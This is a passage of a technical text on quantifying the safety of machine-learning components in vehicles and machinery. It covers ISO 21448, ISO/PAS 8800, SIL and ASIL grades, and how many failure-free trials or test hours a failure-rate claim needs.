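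None of these steps produces an ASIL. ISO 21448 keeps the ideas of severity and controllability from ISO 26262, but developers only have to decide whether each is zero. This initial evaluation does not include exposure. Putze and colleagues consider this a step backwards from the ASIL scheme and criticise the standard for giving no reasons. They also found that the clauses on risk evaluation, triggering conditions and test strategy never require developers to quantify risk.

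The coarser scheme catches some hazards that the ASIL scheme misses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such hazard from work at the chipmaker Qualcomm. A hands-off driving feature relies on a perception system to confirm that the road is suitable. If the system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering.

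In their ISO 26262 analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues graded this hazard QM, below ASIL A, because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis, they gave it a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2. With those classes, ISO 26262 allows a QM grade only if exposure is low, but ISO 21448 does not use exposure and requires an acceptance criterion. Their work shows that a network without an ASIL can still need safety evidence, but it does not show that the feature is dangerous, because they assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it.

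### From an accident rate to a test distance

Developers can base an acceptance criterion on the argument that the system is at least as safe as a comparable existing one, that it prevents more harm than it causes, or that reducing the risk further would not be reasonably practicable. They can also compare the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. They then need a validation target, which is a test result that would show that the system meets the criterion.

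An annex to ISO 21448 uses automatic emergency braking as an example. A false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. The example requires that unnecessary braking occur no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a version of the requirement that the system prevent more harm than it causes.

The figures here are invented, but the method is the standard's. Suppose that drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 120,000 rear-end collisions. The average distance between collisions is

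600 billion km ÷ 120,000 = 5 million km,

so the accepted rate A is 1 in 5 million km, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per km.

How far must test cars drive to show that the braking system meets this rate? The usual model treats false alarms as independent events with a constant average rate. If the true rate were exactly A, the chance of driving a distance τ without any false alarm would be e^(−Aτ). The developer chooses τ so that this chance is small, for example 5 per cent:

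τ = −ln(0.05) ÷ A ≈ 3.0 × 5 million km ≈ 15 million km.

A system worse than the limit would then have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The system fails the test if it brakes unnecessarily even once. The team cannot then extend the drive, because repeated extensions would give a bad system more chances to pass. From the start, the team could instead plan a longer test in which a few such events are allowed.

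The target is strict because it treats each unnecessary braking as a collision. ISO 21448 allows developers to divide the accepted accident rate by the chance that a braking leads to harm. Suppose that another car is close behind in one case out of ten, and that its driver fails to stop in half of those cases. If every resulting collision counts as harm, the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is

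2 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per km,

or once in 250,000 km. The test distance falls from 15 million km to 750,000 km. The braking system is the same as before, and the saving comes entirely from the two assumed probabilities.

Putze and colleagues object to this step. The standard's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they can depend on the system itself. For example, an automated car that mostly uses motorways spends more time behind trucks, so it encounters falling ice more often. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury. Putze and colleagues would add up the contributions from every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event.

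For a missed pedestrian, a different breakdown in the same annex is more useful. A network can miss a person only when a person is there, so the rate of dangerous misses is

how often people step into the car's path × the share of them that the network misses.

If people step into the path once in 10,000 km and the developer can accept one miss in 10 million km, the network may miss one person in 1,000. This share resembles a PFD because it is the chance of failing when the function is needed. The developer can estimate how often people step into the path from traffic data, and the share missed from recorded scenes. If each estimate holds with 97.5 per cent confidence, their product, the number of misses per km, holds with at least 95 per cent. The share missed is still not a SIL or an ASIL, because ISO 21448 has no table that converts it to a grade.

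### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Mohseni and colleagues observed that SOTIF (ISO 21448) treats a learned model as a black box. It calls for developers to improve the model's performance and robustness, which is the difficult part. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the model itself and the data used to develop it. It also applies to AI outside SOTIF's scope, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

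The official scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements as well as functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2024), but the document handles these errors differently from the insufficiencies. It is often described as covering functional insufficiencies and leaving everything else to ISO 26262, which is roughly right.

| Problem | Example in a pedestrian detector | Treatment |
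|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | A memory cell in the processor breaks | ISO 26262, adapted where necessary |
| Conventional systematic fault | A programming error swaps two camera inputs | ISO 26262, adapted where necessary |
| Functional insufficiency of the AI | The network misses people who carry umbrellas | ISO 21448, with added guidance on AI |

A project therefore begins by deciding which standard covers each part of the system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the parts around them. ISO 21448 is unnecessary here because the system has no complex sensors.

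Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer then follows an AI safety life cycle. For a pedestrian detector, the developer starts with a safety requirement from the vehicle's designers, such as a limit on missed people, and turns it into AI safety requirements, which are testable properties of the network. One such requirement might limit the number of consecutive camera frames in which the network misses a person within braking distance.

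The developer also has to define the input space, the range of inputs that the network must handle. For pedestrian detection, this could include darkness, rain, distance, posture and partial concealment behind parked cars. This partly addresses the missing specification that concerned Salay and Czarnecki, because the developer has to list the circumstances in which the network must find a pedestrian but does not have to describe what one looks like. An assessor can then check whether the tests covered those circumstances, although the list may omit one that matters.

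The data have their own life cycle, in which engineers analyse how flaws in a dataset could lead to harm, set requirements for it, design and build it, check it, and maintain it. If the analysis shows that children at night are rare in the training images, a requirement can set a minimum number of such images. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as part of a general shift in safety work from the implementation towards data and tools.

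Testing, safety analysis and measures during operation come next. According to the battery study, however, the AI may turn out to be unable to meet its requirements. The designers then have to revisit the safety concept for the whole system. In a car, they might add a radar or lower the maximum speed so that they can give the network an easier target.

An assurance argument connects this work to the claim that the AI is safe enough. It has the same role as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers work on the assurance argument throughout the system's life. They can't leave it until the end, because it determines which evidence they need to collect.

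ISO relies on an argument because it considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-changing, to specify in detail which process or product characteristics would make the remaining risk acceptably low. A developer must therefore explain why the chosen methods are sufficient for the particular project, and an assessor must judge that explanation without tables of methods like those in ISO 26262.

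### Whether a network gets an ASIL or an error rate

ISO/PAS 8800 does not determine an ASIL for a network, because the vehicle-level analysis that sets the ASIL is outside the document's scope. If the vehicle's designers have given pedestrian detection an ASIL B requirement, the network's developer has to address it.

ISO/PAS 8800 also does not supply error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that the standard assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable requirements, such as error rates, and assigned them to the AI component. According to the paper, this has not happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. A developer of such a system can follow the AI safety life cycle and still not know how many errors the network is allowed to make.

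*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as an attempt to combine the vehicle standards into one framework for automated driving, particularly at Level 3 and at Level 4, where the car needs no human fallback within its design conditions. The paper also says it is difficult to rely on standards alone when a single AI system turns sensor data directly into driving, a design for which validated standards do not yet exist.

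*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers a large language model that contributes to steering a car, where a late answer could be as dangerous as a wrong one. The paper finds the solutions in both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour fits human values.

ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements and the life cycle. DIN's project pages list two technical reports in preparation since 2 June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). The work on metrics could help developers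 choose comparable measures of error.

### One incident per 10,000 hours

Another project aims to quantify AI safety directly. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CRI dated 8 September 2026, announced an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries take part. According to the report, current standards offer only general principles and lack detailed rules for automated driving.

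Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the project mainly aims to set quantitative indicators for AI safety and measures to control risk from analysis to operation. For automated driving, Li's key figure was a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which the project would divide among AI subsystems in different scenarios. Li treated this limit as well known and cited no source for it.

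A limit of one incident in 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁴ per hour, while SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour in continuous use. If every incident were a dangerous failure, the limit would be ten times too high even for SIL 1. Splitting it equally among five subsystems, any of which could cause an incident, would allow each 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still too high for SIL 1.

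The comparison depends on what counts as an incident ("Vorfall" in the German text), which the CRI report does not define. It could mean a crash, a dangerous manoeuvre, a request for the driver to take over, or any wrong output from the AI. If 100,000 automated cars each drove for 300 hours a year, they would have 3,000 incidents a year at the limit. That would be alarming if the incidents were crashes but might be tolerable if most were brief, harmless errors.

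In the emergency braking example, two such rates for the same car differ by a factor of 20. At an average of 50 km/h, the accepted rates were one collision per 100,000 hours and one unnecessary braking event per 5,000 hours. Li's limit lies between them. If fewer than one incident in ten were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would fall below 10⁻⁵ per hour and so reach the SIL 1 band. Until the project defines an incident, nobody can convert its limit, or a subsystem's share of that limit, into a SIL.

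The CRI report also gives no ISO project number, so it is unclear how the project relates to the new ISO 8800 series or to the technical report on metrics. A plan to allocate a rate to AI subsystems goes further than ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves developers to set their own.

### Triggering conditions that nobody has listed

All of these calculations leave out triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. The sum proposed by Putze and colleagues gives an upper bound on the probability of harm only under their stated assumption that all harm comes from combinations the developers have identified. If a network also fails on people in carnival costumes, and nobody has listed costumes, the total omits that risk.

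Road testing partly answers the objection because it counts outcomes and needs no list of causes. If test cars drive 15 million km without braking unnecessarily, the result puts an upper limit on the combined rate of unnecessary braking from all causes, including unknown ones. But the limit applies only to driving like that in the test, so ISO 21448 requires an argument that the tests sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios. Engineers choose routes according to the differences they already consider important, so a condition may be missing from the test roads because nobody thought of it.

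So much driving is also expensive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the cost, including simulation, targeted scenarios and the use of earlier data. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. The ratings are their own judgement, as they acknowledge, but the difficulty with earlier data is concrete, because they found no established method for adjusting probabilities measured on an earlier system to fit a new one.

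Defenders of the SOTIF approach can reply that developers don't have to find every hazardous scenario before release. The developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and then checks that estimate in the field, as ISO 21448 requires. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for collecting field data, reassessing the risk, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the AI where necessary. Hazardous scenarios discovered on the road thus move from the unknown hazardous area to the known one.

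This is a reasonable way to manage risk, but it makes the claim at release weaker than a SIL claim for a valve with a measured failure rate. The first evidence of a new triggering condition may be an injury. Near misses are harder to collect, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian records no detection. The error comes to light only through another sensor, a driver's sudden braking or a later review of the video. Retraining can then remove the weakness, but it also changes the network's behaviour on other inputs, so the developer has to show how much of the old test evidence still applies.

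## Whether a fixed network can have a failure probability

If a network with fixed parameters misses a worker in a picture, it will miss that worker every time it receives the same picture, until somebody retrains it. Under IEC 61508, this is a systematic failure, and the standard reserves failure rates for hardware that breaks at random. Yet developers routinely give the same network an error rate, such as five missed people in 1,000.

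Safety engineers used to assume that random faults occur only in hardware and that software fails only systematically. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues from two German occupational safety bodies consider this assumption untenable for most machine learning. Their main example is a system that keeps learning in use. A fixed network is the harder case because nothing about the network itself is random.

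### Fixed errors and random inputs

The usual argument for assigning a failure probability predates today's neural networks. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argued that the word "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures happen. A program that fails on some input will fail on it again, but nobody knows when the next such input will arrive. Because the times of failure are uncertain, Littlewood concluded that the same measures of reliability suit hardware and software. Engineers had already set a target PFD of 0.001 for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

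Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the corresponding formula for a learned model:

probability of failure = Σ w(x) × P(x).

The sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is how often x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The probability of failure is thus the total frequency of the inputs the model gets wrong.

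Suppose a network watches a robot cell and has to stop the robot when somebody enters, which happens less than once a year. To keep the calculation short, suppose only five different pictures of a person are possible. At plant 1 people enter through a door, and at plant 2 they duck under a low barrier.

| Picture | Network's answer | Frequency at plant 1 | Frequency at plant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
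| Standing, bright light | right | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Walking, bright light | right | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Standing, dim light | right | 0.095 | 0.200 |
| Crouching, bright light | wrong | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Crouching, dim light | wrong | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The network is identical at both plants and makes the same two mistakes. At plant 1 its probability of failure is 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band. At plant 2 it is 0.080 + 0.020 = 0.1, which is too high for any SIL.

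Pai also proves that for a model that answers yes or no, this probability equals the generalisation error, the measure machine learning researchers use for performance on unseen data. The error rate on test pictures therefore estimates the failure probability, provided that each kind of picture is as common in the test as in use.

The formula also applies to models that generate their outputs partly at random, as chatbots usually do. For these models, w(x) is the chance of a wrong answer to x and can take any value from 0 to 1.

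### Charging the errors to the hardware budget

If a network's errors have a probability, an assessor can compare that probability with the target for the whole safety function. Braband and Schäbe propose a failure budget on this basis, with the network's share taken from the allowance for random hardware failures.

Their worked example is a SIL 1 function, for which they take 0.1 as the maximum PFD. They allow 0.05 for hardware failures and 0.05 for the algorithm. The algorithm measures one number for each object and labels the object "right" if the number is above a threshold and "left" otherwise. The measurements in each class follow a normal distribution. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous mistake, its probability α is the share of the left class's distribution that lies above the threshold.

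The algorithm has to learn the centre and the spread of that curve from a sample, and both estimates may be off. Braband and Schäbe therefore put a confidence interval around each estimate and calculate α from the least favourable values. They write γ for the chance that a true value lies outside its interval. With two estimates, the algorithm's share of the budget is

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125.

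The share is thus split equally between the errors that the designers expect and the possibility that their estimates are wrong. Adding the whole of 2γ is cautious, because it amounts to assuming that the algorithm always fails when an estimate lies outside its interval. To keep α at 0.025, the designers must place the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the centre of the curve.

Braband and Schäbe's use of γ depends on the probability that this particular interval is wrong. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian methods, and therefore an assumption about which values were plausible before anyone saw the data. An ordinary confidence level describes only how often a method produces correct intervals over many samples.

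With a shared budget, designers must also trade hardware against software. The tank's shutdown had a hardware PFD of about 0.0044 with yearly tests and a target of 0.005. A network added to that shutdown would have only about 0.0006 left for its errors. Testing the hardware twice a year would halve its PFD and leave about 0.0028 for the network, but it would not reduce the network's errors.

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assume they know the true shape of the curves. Nobody knows that shape for camera images, and knowing it matters more as the target gets stricter. With the same split at SIL 4, α would be 0.000025, or one left object in 40,000. A normal distribution can fit thousands of measurements well and still be badly wrong about such rare cases.

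Braband and Schäbe also warn against simply counting errors. If a network misclassifies one training example, it will probably misclassify similar inputs too, so one error can indicate failures across a whole region of inputs. Some errors also matter more than others and should be given more weight. They leave open, as a research question, how to build a safety argument when the process that generated the data is unknown, even if the data are just points on a plane.

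### Khlaaf's objection to hardware reliability methods

Khlaaf (2023) rejects applying hardware reliability methods to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper from the security company Trail of Bits. One such method is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. It works for hardware because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it breaks. But because it focuses on single parts, it can overlook accidents in which every part works but the parts interact dangerously.

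Software fails because of mistakes in its design. Khlaaf gives the example of a program in which two processes wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. Knowing the program's failure rate would not help anyone find that mistake. Khlaaf therefore considers measuring software safety through random failures both technically infeasible and unhelpful for finding the design problems that cause the failures.

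Khlaaf doesn't think the usual software methods are enough for AI either. Those methods assume that how people design and build a program determines what it does. The design of a machine learning model determines only how the model learns, and what it learns depends on the data. Khlaaf would therefore also examine where the data came from and assess the risks of the system as a whole.

The robot cell supports part of this objection. Engineers can't tell from a PFD of 0.005 at plant 1 that crouching is the problem. To fix the network, they need to examine the pictures in which it missed a person and find out why, perhaps because the training data contained few crouching people. An assessor who relied only on the PFD would miss a weakness that becomes serious at plant 2.

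However, this argument against relying on the number alone does not show that the number is meaningless. "Technically infeasible" is also too strong for moderate targets. Ladkin's chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that engineers have successfully used statistical methods to assess protection-system software in British nuclear plants.

Khlaaf's point about learning even strengthens the case for measurement. If careful development does not determine what a network learns, a record of that development is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program. Somebody therefore has to examine how the finished network behaves, and one way to do that is to measure its error rate.

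### Whether runs of a network resemble coin tosses

An error rate from past runs predicts future runs only if each run ends in success or failure, the chance of failure stays the same, and earlier runs do not affect later ones. Statisticians call such a series of runs a Bernoulli process, and repeated coin tosses are an example. An advisory annex to IEC 61508 uses this model to assess existing software.

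Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that most software breaks these conditions. One of their example programs works 65,535 times and fails the next time because a counter overflows. Another mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day.

Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that neither example is a Bernoulli process, so neither discredits the method. Engineers who want independent trials have to reset the program's memory before each one. The date is an input to the second program, and success on past dates gives no grounds for confidence about a kind of date the program has never processed.

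The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin-toss model may suit a simple interlock without memory. A frozen image network often has no memory either. Pai points out that the output of a feedforward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, depends on the current input alone. In this respect, such a network fits the model better than many conventional programs do, although the surrounding software may have a memory, for instance if that software tracks a person from one picture to the next.

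Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. Tudor's company sells a tool for this. Such proof helps little with a network that recognises people, because the network has no full specification.

The greater difficulty for networks is that consecutive inputs resemble each other. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, presents evidence that the inputs on which a program fails can form connected regions. If the inputs change gradually, the program may run for a long time without entering such a region, even a large one, and the chance of failure is not constant.

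Consecutive pictures from a camera are correlated, since a person who is crouching in one is usually still crouching in the next. Suppose a network misses people in one picture out of ten. If the misses were independent, it would miss three pictures in a row once in 1,000 times. If they all came from postures that people hold for several seconds, it would do so nearly once in ten times.

Pai acknowledges this problem when deriving requirements for an aircraft braking system that reads runway signs. The derivation assumes independent images, but Pai says engineers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences. For the robot cell, engineers could count each entry by a person, rather than each picture, as one trial. Entries on different days by different people are much closer to independent than pictures taken a fraction of a second apart.

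### One network with many probabilities

Even with well-defined trials, the failure probability is a property of the network and its input distribution together. Littlewood made the same point about ordinary software, observing that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In 2000 there was no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

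Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, offer a partial solution. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how reliably the network answers within each cell, and weight the results by how often each cell occurs in the intended application. In the robot example, engineers who knew that the network misses everyone who crouches could predict how often it would fail at plant 2 from how often people enter there crouching. But this works only for differences that the cells capture. If plant 2 also had a reflective floor that confused the network, and the cells did not capture it, the prediction would be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues also demonstrated their tool only on simplified cases.

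The input distribution can also change at a single plant. Light is often dimmer in winter, and a new uniform may make workers look different from those in the training pictures. Pai therefore wants engineers to consider how long they can expect the distribution to remain stable. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) proposes watching for such shifts during operation and updating the estimated risk. This could warn a plant that its old failure probability no longer applies, but it would not supply the correct answers needed to measure a new one.

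Retraining can change a network's failure probability because it alters which inputs the network gets wrong. Littlewood noted that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its operation since the repair. Daniels and Tudor likewise require engineers to restart the count after any change, unless they can justify keeping the old data.

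A failure probability calculated for ordinary use does not apply when someone attacks the network deliberately. An intruder who knows that the network misses crouching people can enter plant 1 on hands and knees, and the network will fail every time despite its PFD of 0.005. Ladkin accepts that statistical models are harder to apply when the inputs that trigger a failure do not arrive at random. Assurance against deliberate attack therefore needs separate evidence.

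The average can hide a weakness even without an attacker, as in the earlier example of pedestrians in wheelchairs. At plant 1, a function can meet its target on average and still give no protection to a technician who always works close to the floor. An assessor therefore also needs error rates for separate groups, including those that are rare in the data.

Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. A valve may fail sooner in salty air than in a dry building. But engineers have long experience of what wears out a valve, while a network may depend on details nobody has noticed, such as the bright vests most people wore in the training pictures.

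Conventional equipment can also have hidden inputs. Ladkin retells a case in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer believed that the radar did not use those signals, but one small component took its timing from them. A test of the radar under normal reception would have produced an excellent reliability figure that did not hold under jamming.

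### Which part of the dispute is about words

The choice between calling a network's errors random or systematic is mostly a matter of terminology. Littlewood, Ladkin, and Daniels and Tudor all accept that software that fails in some circumstances will fail again when those circumstances recur. Ladkin describes probability as an interpretation that people place on a situation, subject to certain constraints, rather than a property of the software. On that view, a network's errors can be systematic under the IEC definition and still have a probability.

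The label matters in practice because assessors treat the two kinds of failure differently. Braband and Schäbe describe the software itself as behaving randomly, which is misleading for a frozen network. But their budget works just as well if the randomness comes from the inputs, and the developer still has to show that the work was disciplined.

The disagreement about evidence is more serious. A developer has to show that the test inputs resemble those in use, that the trials are close to independent, and that no unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result. According to Ladkin, decades of experience and analysis have led the people who build, run and regulate nuclear plants to believe that they understand the conditions their shutdown systems face. A company with a new person detector, by contrast, may have only a few months of video from a handful of sites.

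Such a company could test its assumption by measuring the error rate at many plants that differ in lighting, layout and clothing. If the rate ranged from 0.005 to 0.1, the company could not justify a SIL claim at the next plant with a single figure. If the rate stayed near 0.005 at all of them, the claim would be much stronger, but it would still apply only to that version of the network and to plants similar to those tested.

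## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose the company with the new person detector has recorded 299 occasions when somebody entered a robot cell, and the network stopped the robot every time. The company wants to know how low a failure probability it can claim. The calculation uses only the number of passes and failures, so it is the same for a valve, a neural network or a language model.

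### Trials without a failure

A network with failure probability p passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more, a tester makes n large enough that such a network would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p.

For p = 0.01, the smallest such n is 299. The company can therefore reject with 95 per cent confidence a failure probability at or above 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2. For a function in continuous use, the number of test hours needed is 3 divided by the hourly failure rate, as in the emergency braking example.

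| SIL | Upper limit of PFD | Demands without failure | Upper limit of PFH | Hours without failure | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years |

People enter the cell less than once a year, so a single plant would take about 300 years or more to supply 299 real demands. Engineers can stage entries instead, or collect them from many plants. For functions in continuous use, the only way to collect operating hours faster is to run more machines. A thousand machines running day and night would take about four months to reach the 3 million hours needed for SIL 2.

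The 95 per cent describes the test rather than the network. If a test centre received only networks with a failure probability of 0.01, about 5 in 100 would pass, and all of those would be too unreliable for SIL 2.

A network that meets the limit can also fail the test. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through without a failure, it needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit, whatever the limit is. For a limit of 0.01, that is about one failure in 2,800 entries.

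For software with a long record of use, Braband and Schäbe give figures of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure matches the table, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times higher than the table's. They do not derive either figure, but the rule reproduces both if the SIL 1 figure uses the strict end of its band, a rate of 10⁻⁶, and the SIL 4 figure uses the lenient end of its band, 10⁻⁸. Using the strict end for both would raise the SIL 4 figure to 3 billion hours.

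According to Daniels and Tudor, part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, the level at which such testing takes longest. Part 7 acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### When a trial fails

A tester who plans from the start to allow a failure, as in the braking example, needs more trials. Rejecting a failure probability of 0.01 takes 299 trials if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed, and 628 if two are. In general, rejecting a failure probability of p takes about 3 ÷ p, 4.7 ÷ p, and 6.3 ÷ p trials, respectively.

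Suppose instead that a company plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure. A network with a failure probability of 0.01 can then pass with no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Retraining the network to fix the failure would restart the count.

### Where testing alone runs out

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applies similar arithmetic to aircraft. The target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

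They also examined two ways of shortening the test. One is to find and remove faults, then predict the repaired program's reliability from the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

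The other approach is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. But if joint failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a year of testing will probably show none, and engineers who assume independence will underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. The same objection applies to combining three neural networks and multiplying their error rates.

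Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. With a tenth of a second per test, their theoretical test time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 16 days at one input a month. A person detector that acts on rare entries fits this case. A computer can run thousands of recorded entries through a network overnight, but people need much longer to collect and label the recordings.

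Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent is harder than only setting a limit on it. Testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96, and this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock obtained manageable distances for less severe events: 3.9 million failure-free miles for the human rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Their conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" is therefore strongest for deaths.

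Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure silly in a mailing-list debate in December 2025 because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before anyone allows mass use. Results from a fleet of 100,000 cars can show afterwards whether allowing mass use was a good decision.

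Strigini had made the underlying argument much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. For an even chance of 10⁹ more, an observer must first record 10⁹ failure-free hours.

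Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims more than this must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test, and they doubted that developers usually have such reasons. They noted that draft British guidance for nuclear plants instead set 0.0001 as the lowest PFD that designers could claim for safety software, so they had to add separate protection.

### Starting from a justified belief

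Assessors usually know something about a product before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a probability and update it as results come in. The ordinary method requires a complete distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate is. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details they assumed without justification.

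Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. Of the distributions that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. For example, an assessor may be 90 per cent sure before any test that the person detector fails on at most 1 entry in 1,000, and want to become 95 per cent sure that it fails on at most 1 in 100.

The worst case puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 0.001 and the other 10 per cent just above 0.01, because a network slightly over the limit is the hardest bad network to expose. After n passes the assessor's confidence is

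0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ),

which reaches 0.95 after 83 trials. The number of trials changes greatly with the initial belief.

| Confidence in 0.001 before testing | Passes needed for 95% confidence in 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose starting belief is below about 56 per cent needs more than the 299 trials of the simple rule. In the last row the assessor needs no trials, because the conclusion is already part of the starting belief.

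Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the 275 million miles. They found that an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

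A failure increases the amount of testing needed by more here than under the simple rule. After a single failure, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure probability the network could have. If that is 1 in 100,000, the requirement in the person-detector example rises from 83 trials to 764. It rises because the worst case is now that the assessor's 90 per cent confidence was in an almost perfect network, which would hardly ever have produced the failure.

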